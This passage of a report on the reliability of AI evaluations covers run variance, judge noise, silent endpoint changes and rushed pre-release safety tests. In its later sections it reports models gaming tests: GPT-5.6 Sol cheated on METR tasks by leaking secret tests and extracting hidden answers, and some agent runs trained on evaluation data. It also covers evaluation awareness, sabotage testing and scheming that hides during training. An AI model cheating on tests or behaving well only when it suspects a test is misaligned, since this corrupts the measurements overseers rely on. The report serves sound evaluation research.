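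Telling the best agent from the worst on one model would take about 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model. These numbers may be too low, because they are based on the widest gaps the researchers happened to observe. In one model family, the larger model outperformed the smaller one by 0.0091, and with about 150 runs of each, this difference was clearly not due to chance. Someone who ran each model only once would still have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

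A few runs were enough to show that the agents could improve on the starting program, since every run that followed the rules did so across the six pairings. A few runs were also enough to get a better result. Keeping the best of three attempts, chosen on data the agents were allowed to use, raised the typical final score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model. But ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the evaluation data. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs, so the team has to reject such runs before it picks the best one.

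The results cover only one task, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used the models through hosted services, so some of the variation may reflect changes on the provider's side. The gains were also partly specific to the test period, since the improved programs kept only about a third of their advantage over the original on flights from the following year.

### Judges that change their verdicts

A model judge adds its own noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) kept the answers of ten models fixed and had four judges grade them ten times at temperature zero. The service reported the same version of each judge throughout. On Arena-Hard, the judge compares each answer with a reference answer and names a winner or a tie. On MT-Bench, it scores each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows how often two repeated gradings of the same answers differed on which answer was better.

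| Judge | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 14.71% |

Sonnet 4.6 was steadier than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard but less steady on MT-Bench, so a judge's noise has to be measured on the benchmark being used. Ayyagari did not prevent the service from reusing stored verdicts, so these rates may be too low, and reuse could explain part of Haiku's consistency. *Behind Aggregate Scores* found a rate of 21.2% on Arena-Hard, much higher than any of these, which suggests that the set-up also matters.

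Most of the changes cancelled out over hundreds of prompts. Each judge's top-ranked model stayed the same across runs. Gemini picked the same top five in all ten runs, but Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of the pairs of runs.

Re-running a judge does not address two larger sources of uncertainty, the number of prompts and the choice of judge. Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, and Ayyagari estimated that even a noiseless judge would leave five to seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking unresolved. The judges Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed about the order of roughly 8 of the 45 pairs of models, although answers cut off by a length limit may have contributed.

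### Gaps that one run can establish

In all of these experiments, large gaps between models persisted when runs were repeated, but the order of closely matched models often changed. How large a gap must be to persist depends on how much scores vary between runs. The table illustrates this for two agents on the same 500 tasks, using the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues observed and used for planning.

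| Standard deviation between runs | Observed gap needed for significance, one run each | True gap found 80% of the time, one run each | True gap found 80% of the time, five runs each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 points | 1.9 points | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 1.5 points | 4.2 points | 5.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 1.8 points | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | 3.2 points |

At the median spread, a 2-point lead in single runs is weak evidence of which agent is better, even on those same tasks. A 10-point lead is convincing, and Devstral-2's 47-point lead over Qwen3-32B with nano-agent is clear without repeated runs. For the team's 200 tasks, the spread would be about 1.6 times as large if the tasks were equally unstable. The team could then reliably detect a gap of about 9 points with one run of each model, or about 4 points with five runs of each. These thresholds account only for re-run noise and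 apply to one pair of models, so claims about other tasks or a ranking of all four models require larger gaps.

A single run gives no direct measure of how much an agent's score varies between runs. The evaluator has to use a figure from similar tests or repeat at least part of the benchmark, and some tests require too much computing to repeat in a few days. In *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), each attempt to improve a scientific model had eight high-end graphics processors for 12 hours. The four agents' improvements averaged 10.4%, 9.6%, 6.8% and 4.4%, but Zhong and colleagues decline to treat these figures as a ranking because long runs vary too much.

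## Monitoring of live services and the limits of version pinning

Repeating a test shows how much a score varies by chance only if the service stays the same between runs. Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through an endpoint, the network address at which a provider answers requests, and they cannot see what runs behind it. Their main precaution is to pin the version by requesting a snapshot instead of an alias. If the provider serves the snapshot as promised, the weights stay the same, but the serving layer can still change. This layer is everything between the weights and the user, including request routing, numerical precision, filters and default settings.

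### What providers promise

A model's name does not reliably show whether it is pinned. Most of the examples in the table come from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which surveyed what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes after release.

| Identifier | Provider | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | OpenAI | A dated snapshot |
| gpt-5 | OpenAI | An alias |
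| claude-opus-5-5 | Anthropic | A fixed snapshot, although the name has no date |
| Auto-updated Gemini alias | Google | The latest stable Gemini model |
| deepseek-chat | DeepSeek | Ten successive releases over 19 months |

All nine developers use version numbers or dates in their identifiers, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin, and only two publish which snapshots their aliases currently point to.

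Even a pinned snapshot can behave differently from one month to the next. Huang (2026) notes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that Anthropic's promise of a constant model does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. Anthropic's documentation describes the effects of changing these parts as "minor differences".

Abraham and Bucknall surveyed nine developers and found none that lets outsiders confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the published safety evaluation. The GPT-5 system card, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" without linking them to a dated snapshot. Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but these record launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. One person scored the survey, and a second researcher audited the scores. The survey measures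 what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company changes its models often.

### A changed answer is not always a lost ability

Public concern about this problem grew in July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* They compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

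Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version was working out the answer, so the score had changed because the model's usual answer had changed. Chen and colleagues had also counted code as a failure if it would not run exactly as the model returned it. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, so even correct programs failed this check.

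The two versions also had different dates in their names, so the comparison cannot show whether a pinned snapshot can change. It does show that an evaluator who detects a change still has to find out what kind it is. A new answer format can break an application or a harness even when the model has lost no ability, and a team can often fix this by changing the program that reads the answers.

### Changes under a fixed identifier

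Huang found a clearer case while studying how ten models answer moral dilemmas. Huang requested one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by the same fixed identifier throughout. At low reasoning effort, the model used its thinking mode, in which it writes out reasoning before answering, on 59% of repeated runs in June and on none in August. With a new configuration intended to restore thinking, the model used it on every run, but Huang treats that as a different set-up, not a repeat of the June experiment.

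The model's answers also changed over time when thinking was switched off. The effect of option order on its answers, measured on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, fell from 0.176 to 0.091 in about seven weeks. The model also began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary medicine that it had previously answered. A second measure, which compared questions asking whether the model approved with questions asking whether it opposed, stayed at 0.273, so an evaluator who tracked only that measure would have seen no change.

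The estimated fall in the order effect is imprecise because it rests on 11 matched groups of questions, although two larger comparisons also showed a fall. Huang could not identify the cause and found no notice from Anthropic. The disappearance of thinking is harder to attribute to chance. If the model still used thinking 59% of the time, the probability that ten independent requests would all return without it would be about 1 in 7,500.

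Other models in the study changed much less. Huang sent identical prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 four weeks apart, and the answers agreed 97.5% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested two weeks apart, agreement was 98.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers agreed 85.6% of the time over 3 to 14 days, but its overall stance hardly moved, which suggests that its answers simply vary more from one run to the next.

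In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a 2026 audit of essay grading, Sunkavalli had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays, and 11 of them grade another 1,400 in English. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted a "silent drift", in which upgrading from one named version to another would make a model a harsher or milder grader while its agreement with human graders stayed about the same. Harshness changed in all five upgrades, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000, but agreement also changed in four of them. Sunkavalli reported that the results had refuted the prediction, but they are still evidence of drift between versions.

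The audit included a separate check for changes in a model's behaviour under the same name. Sunkavalli had every model grade a canary set of 12 essays at temperature zero in three sweeps during data collection. The sweeps revealed that the provider had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 4 partway through, when all 12 requests failed, but they triggered no alarm about changed behaviour. This is some evidence against large changes during the collection period. However, three sweeps of 12 essays could easily miss a small change, and they provide little evidence about what might happen over seven weeks.

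### When the servers are at fault

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, explains how faults in the company's systems lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September, although the model weights had not changed.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change then made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. On 25 August, a faulty setting on another group of servers caused Claude to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, a code change exposed a hidden bug in the software that selects the next token.

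Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems its users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging also hides such faults. If a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, sending 16% of requests to the wrong servers lowers the average score by 3.2 points, and sending 0.8% there lowers it by less than 0.2. An individual evaluator could see a much larger effect or none, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Two teams could therefore have correctly tested the same snapshot on the same day and obtained different scores.

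### Watching 189 endpoints

One customer's complaint cannot show how common such changes are. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They kept the cost down by sending only the letter "x" and requesting one token in reply.

The reply alone would reveal little, but some providers also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the likeliest next tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so a monitor has to compare averages. If two batches of replies mention *T* different tokens, and token *i* has an average log probability of *aᵢ* in the first batch and *bᵢ* in the second, the test statistic is

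S = (1/T) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

A permutation test then shows whether *S* is unusually large. The evaluator mixes the two batches, splits them at random many times and recalculates *S* each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one.

In laboratory tests on five small open models, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one small adjustment to the weights. They estimate that checking an endpoint every hour with their method would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a method based on 100 algebra questions. Across all the changes they tried, their method was at least about as accurate as the algebra questions.

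The researchers used a much stricter rule for live services, raising an alarm only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0, which means token probabilities had changed by a typical factor of about 2.7. By this rule they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of them. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

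Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because the researchers mostly monitored companies that host such models. If the Azure, OpenAI and xAI endpoints all served closed models, the published totals imply about 0.27 changes a year on each closed endpoint and 1.1 on each open one. The remaining difference may have more to do with the hosting companies than with the models. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no alarms in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 a year.

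At the overall rate, a team that tests four models for five days has about a 5% chance that at least one endpoint will change this much during the test. If a team repeats a test on one endpoint six months later, the chance that the endpoint will have changed this much is about 35%. The alarm rule excluded smaller changes, which are probably more common. An alarm does not necessarily mean that a benchmark score has changed. At one provider, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

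The method works only where providers return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. Access can also disappear without warning. Within an hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests.

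### Fingerprints made from ordinary answers

A monitor that uses only the text of the answers works with any endpoint but needs many more requests. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe one that sends 800 short requests, made up of repeated samples from a fixed set of prompts. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the resulting collection is the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the monitor calculates an energy distance for each prompt,

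E = 2 × (average distance between answers from different fingerprints) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second),

and adds the results. If the service has not changed, answers from different fingerprints are no further apart than answers from the same one, and *E* is close to zero. The monitor combines the evidence from successive comparisons in much the same way as an e-process.

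To test the monitor, Leshin and colleagues hosted small models themselves and changed one thing at a time while the monitor took a fingerprint every hour. At the next check, it detected a switch to another model family, a version upgrade, a change of serving software and a reduction in numerical precision. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. At one fingerprint every four hours, that would take three days of a five-day window. Most of the researchers work for Project VAIL, which runs the monitor, and they tested deliberate changes on quiet local servers, so independent tests on busy commercial services would be useful.

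### One model, several hosts

More than one company usually hosts an open-weight model, and these hosts can run the same weights on different hardware and software. Many use quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. Of the seven hosts in the *Silent Updates* survey, only Together AI disclosed the quantization of its models. It served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq served the same model at an undisclosed precision. Closed models can also differ between hosts, since Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

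Leshin and colleagues compared several hosts of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each host's fingerprints resembled its own earlier ones more than those of any other host, so the answers alone were enough to identify the host. Moonshot's own endpoint was stable throughout November 2025, while nearly every new fingerprint from DeepInfra's endpoint registered as a change. DeepInfra was more likely to be sending requests to machines with different set-ups than updating the model every few hours. In December the monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

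These comparisons show that the answers differ but not which host gives better ones, because the fingerprints do not measure accuracy. Evaluators ranking open models should use the same host for every run of a given model, name the host in the results, and turn off any gateway feature that picks a host separately for each request. Readers should be careful about applying a score from one host to another.

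### Building a canary set

The coding team in the earlier examples needs to know whether any of its four endpoints changes during the five days. It can build a canary set in a few hours, before it gets access to the new models.

The team should keep the prompts short and never alter them. Some can be ordinary questions whose answers are easy to compare, and a few should resemble the real coding tasks. The team should also include some prompts close to the boundary of what the models refuse, because harmless questions would not have revealed the changed refusals in Huang's study. For each prompt, the team records the full answer, the number of reasoning tokens, the response time, any refusal and any version information that the provider returns. Counting the reasoning tokens for ten prompts would have been enough to show that Sonnet 4.6 had stopped producing them.

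The pass rate on coding tasks makes a poor alarm. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes nearly 400 independent runs before the change and as many after it. Measures on a finer scale, such as log probabilities, answer length or a grade out of 1,000, need far fewer. For a measure that the team compares prompt by prompt, Miller's formula gives the number of prompts as

m = (2.8 × SD / δ)²,

where *δ* is the smallest shift that matters and *SD* is the standard deviation of the change from one prompt to another. In Sunkavalli's essay data, *SD* ranged from 47 to 104 points for different upgrades. With the lower figure, detecting a shift of 19 points takes about 48 essays. Sunkavalli found by simulation that 20 essays would detect four of the five upgrades at least 86% of the time, and that about 100 would detect the smallest, a 19-point shift, 99% of the time.

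The team should send the canaries by the same route as its main runs, because software along the way can add its own text. Huang intercepted requests from Anthropic's command-line program and found that the program added a 17,766-character system prompt and descriptions of 30 tools by default. The canaries should also run at the temperature used in the evaluation. A temperature of zero makes small differences easier to see, but it could hide a change in how the provider samples tokens.

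The team should run at least two sweeps before the main runs, at different times of day, to show how much the answers vary when nothing is known to have changed. If the first sweep comes after the main runs have begun, the team cannot tell whether the service changed before that sweep. Sunkavalli had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4, whose only successful sweep came less than three minutes before its last Portuguese essay. During the main runs, the team can run one sweep at the end of each of its five rounds. If a change appears between the sweeps that follow rounds two and three, only round three is in doubt. Where log probabilities are available, hourly requests cost almost nothing and can narrow down the time of the change further.

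Five sweeps of four models make 20 comparisons. If the team used the usual 5% threshold for each, it would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.25%, and a permutation test then needs several thousand random splits to estimate such a small p-value accurately. A team that checks every hour should use an anytime-valid method instead.

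When an alarm goes off, the team first repeats the sweep, because the cause may be a fault that lasts only a few minutes. If all four models have shifted at once, the most likely explanation is a change in the team's own software. If only one has shifted, the team checks the provider's changelog and status page and asks the provider what happened, although it may not get an answer before the deadline.

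The team then needs to check whether the change affects the benchmark. It can run the affected model five more times on each of a random 50 of the 200 coding tasks and compare the results with the runs from before the alarm. If the answer noise is 1/6, as in Miller's example, and the change affects all tasks about equally, this would usually detect a difference of about 10 points. The 250 runs take two and a half hours with 50 running at a time. If the score has moved, the team should not average the runs from before and after the change. It can rerun the affected rounds for all four models or, if there is no time, report the two periods separately. If the score has not clearly moved, the team reports the alarm and how large a difference the check could have missed.

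A canary set that shows no change is weaker evidence than one that shows a change. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, as the routing fault at Anthropic did at first, a sweep of 20 requests has about a 15% chance of including an affected request.

### What open weights solve

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines knows which version it is testing, and the version cannot change unless the team changes it. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes open models sufficient for reliable evaluation and comparison. They consider closed models suitable for those purposes only in principle until providers guarantee exact versions and keep them available. They make an exception for proofs that a model can do something. If a closed model performs a task once and the evaluator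 keeps the evidence, a later update does not make the result untrue.

The choice of hardware, software and numerical precision can still change an open model's answers, so the team has to record them along with the date and source of the download. Michaelov and colleagues also recommend keeping a copy of the files, because the publisher may replace or remove them. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets another team confirm that it has the same weights. Replicate, one of the hosts in the *Silent Updates* survey, identifies each deployment by such a code and keeps old deployments available.

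None of this helps a team that has to evaluate a closed frontier model, but running an open model locally beside it can still be a useful control. If both models' scores shift halfway through the week, the cause is probably the team's harness rather than the provider. If only the closed model's score shifts, the team's software is a less likely cause.

### When a model is retired

Pinning works only while the provider keeps the snapshot available. Both versions of GPT-3.5 that Chen and colleagues studied in 2023 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments. Retirement can also interrupt a study, as when Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after collecting the Portuguese grades but before the English ones.

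The retirement date sometimes depends on the host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Cohere stopped serving one of its Command R models in September 2025, but Bedrock kept it for another 11 months. An evaluator who needs to repeat an old test may still find the model on another host, though that host's serving layer could affect the result.

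Before a model is retired, a team can keep old and new results comparable by running the model and its replacement on the same tasks. In Sunkavalli's data, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have made an unchanged group of students appear to do 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 essays that people had already graded removed this false decline on average, with a typical remaining error of about 7 points. Once the old model is gone, the team cannot run it on new tasks. If the team saved the full transcripts, it can still regrade them with a better scorer or search them for mistakes.

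## Records of pre-release tests and the time they were given

The coding team's five days are a made-up example, but real testers often get about that long. Developers and outside evaluators now publish some details of their pre-release tests, usually in a system card, the report that a company issues with a new model.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days for safety tests that had taken months on earlier models. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations faster and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be right, because automation speeds up running and scoring known tests more than it speeds up the search for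 unknown problems.

### How long testers have had

The table lists five tests of recent models. The details come from Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), and from METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026). Two of the evaluators are METR, a research group that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other signs of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend.

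| Model | Evaluator | Time | Conclusion | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days | No sabotage of safety research found | Other routes to harm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days | No sabotage of safety research found | Other routes to harm, very rare sabotage |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | None published for its biology test | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Under two weeks | No formal assessment | New experiments to deal with evaluation awareness |
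| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not published | Not capable of fully automating AI research | A reliable time horizon, most alignment testing |

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, gives a longer list. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results. The list quotes system cards and evaluators' reports, but miclchen advises readers to check the originals. It includes only tests whose length was published, so these tests may not be typical of the industry.

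Published testing times can be ambiguous. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, the system card says METR had 15 days for testing, while METR's report says three weeks. The two agree if OpenAI counted working days. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had access four weeks before the release but tested for about three weeks. Comparing testing times requires knowing whether each figure refers to access, active testing or the time before launch.

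### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included statements that it seemed to be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that it would learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It gave no formal assessment, and wrote in a statement for the system card that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

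Evaluation awareness can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a misaligned model recognises 90% of its runs as tests and always behaves well in those. If an evaluator sees 300 clean runs, only 30 could have revealed misbehaviour. The upper limit on how often the model misbehaves when it suspects nothing rises from about 1% to about 10%. If the model recognises 99% of the runs, only three are informative and the limit is 63%.

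More runs of the same scenario would not solve this, because if the model recognises it as a test every time, they add no evidence about how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test. The evaluator has to build more realistic scenarios or suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic tried the second approach in its own tests by inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. That requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

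Apollo declined to draw a conclusion, which gave readers a more accurate account of the evidence than reporting only that it had found no egregious misalignment. That statement would have been true, but many readers would have taken it as reassurance. Apollo's refusal did not delay the release.

### What AISI found in three days

AISI had only three working days with an early snapshot of the same model. Its testers had the model act as a research assistant inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They found none, but found large differences from two earlier models.

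| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies which of two conversations is an evaluation | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested much less often than its predecessors but was better at recognising a test when asked. An evaluator who counted only the mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was becoming less of a problem. Anthropic's own methods also indicated that the model often recognised evaluations without saying so.

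Comparing two conversations measures this ability more reliably, because a model that guesses would be right half the time however inclined it is to suspect a test. The rate for single conversations also depends on how readily the model calls anything a test, so part of the jump to 45.5% may reflect greater suspicion rather than better judgement. Apollo often saw the same model say it was being tested and AISI very rarely did, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenario or the checkpoint.

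AISI's two reports give different rates for how often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated. In the tests for the Opus 4.5 system card, it did so in 26.5% of interactions without reasoning and 36.3% with it. In the tests of Opus 4.6 a few months later, it did so in 11.4%. The scenarios or the scaffold had probably changed, so readers should compare models within one round of testing, not across the two reports.

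Three days were enough partly because the differences were so large. By the usual calculation, about 32 independent conversations per model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 15% and one of 45.5%. AISI had also done much of the work beforehand. During the Opus 4.5 tests, it was already using a scaffold that produced coding sessions models struggled to distinguish from real use, at least on harmless tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods and applies them to four models.

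The absence of sabotage is a weaker finding. AISI cautioned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. AISI had tested only a limited number of scenarios, and the model's ability to recognise them as tests made its good behaviour harder to interpret.

### One set of runs and three time horizons

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in a different way, because the model cheated so often that its score depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time that a skilled person would need. The method fits a curve to the results,

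P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

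| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs can produce such different results because evaluators can count cheating in different ways. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the five cheating attempts, the model has solved three of the remaining five, or 60%. When the rate is still above 50% on the longest tasks, the evaluator has to extend the curve far beyond them to estimate the time horizon, and small changes in the data then change the estimate a lot.

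None of the three ways of handling cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure is METR's standard method, but this may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for solving the wrong problem. Discarding the attempts would exaggerate the model's ability if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. In this case, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

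METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the lower "High" threshold. METR's conclusion may well be correct, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

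With more time, METR could have revised the instructions, closed the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. This might have helped, because METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. But with more than 100 tasks, the work could take much longer than the original runs, and a capable model may find new loopholes in the revised versions.

METR had better access than many outside testers. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR understood this right to cover only confidential information and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the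 evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Looking for abilities against the clock

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, even on the first day of testing, but how much a failure shows depends on how well testers have elicited the model's abilities, which takes an unpredictable amount of time.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 indicate how much elicitation can matter. In one automated test of AI research skills, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. But a prompt telling the model to use its tools more and write its own tests raised its score on SWE-bench Verified only from 80.8% to 81.4%. An evaluator cannot know in advance how much a change will affect a result, and may have time to try only one or two changes in a three-day window.

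Evaluators also have to test the settings where problems occur. In a small pilot, Anthropic let an automated tester interact with Opus 4.6 through ordinary desktop programs such as a spreadsheet. The pilot found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same environment, so the weakness was not new. A team with time only for text conversations could have missed it even after running thousands of them.

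Time limits can distort comparisons in trials with people too. Anthropic asked experts to write, with a model's help, a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, then counted the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18. The groups did not all have the same amount of time.

| Model | Time for participants | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
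| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

On these figures, Opus 4.6 looks less helpful than its predecessor, but the groups had different amounts of time and the results improve with every extra day, so the trial is poor evidence about which model is more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the gap. All three groups were well above the limit of 1.8 critical failures that Anthropic had set for ruling out the risk level in question with this trial.

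Anthropic was also under time pressure, and it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model could in principle have tampered with these tests. Anthropic considers the risk small here because it found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but it warns that hurried teams may accept code they do not fully understand. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, criticises this growing reliance on automation and argues that a few days are not enough for outside testers. He also thinks proper testing would probably have supported releasing the model with the same precautions.

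### The version tested and the version released

Training that continues after an outside test can change how often a model refuses requests, how well it performs or whether it recognises a test. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A team that tested a checkpoint from the start of that stage could have reached very different conclusions about the model from a team that tested one from the end.

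The direction of the error is hard to predict. An early checkpoint may lack an ability that the final model has, or it may show a problem that later training removes or hides. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal, can increase during training and then stop being visible. Testing only the final version could miss this, so testing early checkpoints has some value too.

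In its own tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic runs several checkpoints of a model and reports the highest score any of them achieved, having found that some do better in biology and others in cybersecurity. This is a cautious way to estimate the most a model could do, but it does not describe how a particular version behaves.

With Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared the snapshot that AISI had tested with the final model. The released version refused somewhat fewer legitimate requests and mentioned evaluations somewhat more often. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, so it expected that AISI's tests would also have found no sabotage in the released model. With Opus 4.6, AISI later confirmed that its findings appeared representative of the released model. This is stronger evidence because AISI did not have to rely on Anthropic's comparison.

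OpenAI told the Financial Times that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the models it released. Readers can check this claim only if someone repeats part of the test on the final version. For common behaviour, this need not take long. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 26% to 36%, an evaluator needs about 330 independent runs of each version. If the earlier results are stored, the evaluator only has to run the final version, which takes less than four hours at half an hour per run with 50 running at once. Rare behaviour is much harder to compare this way.

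### Is four weeks enough?

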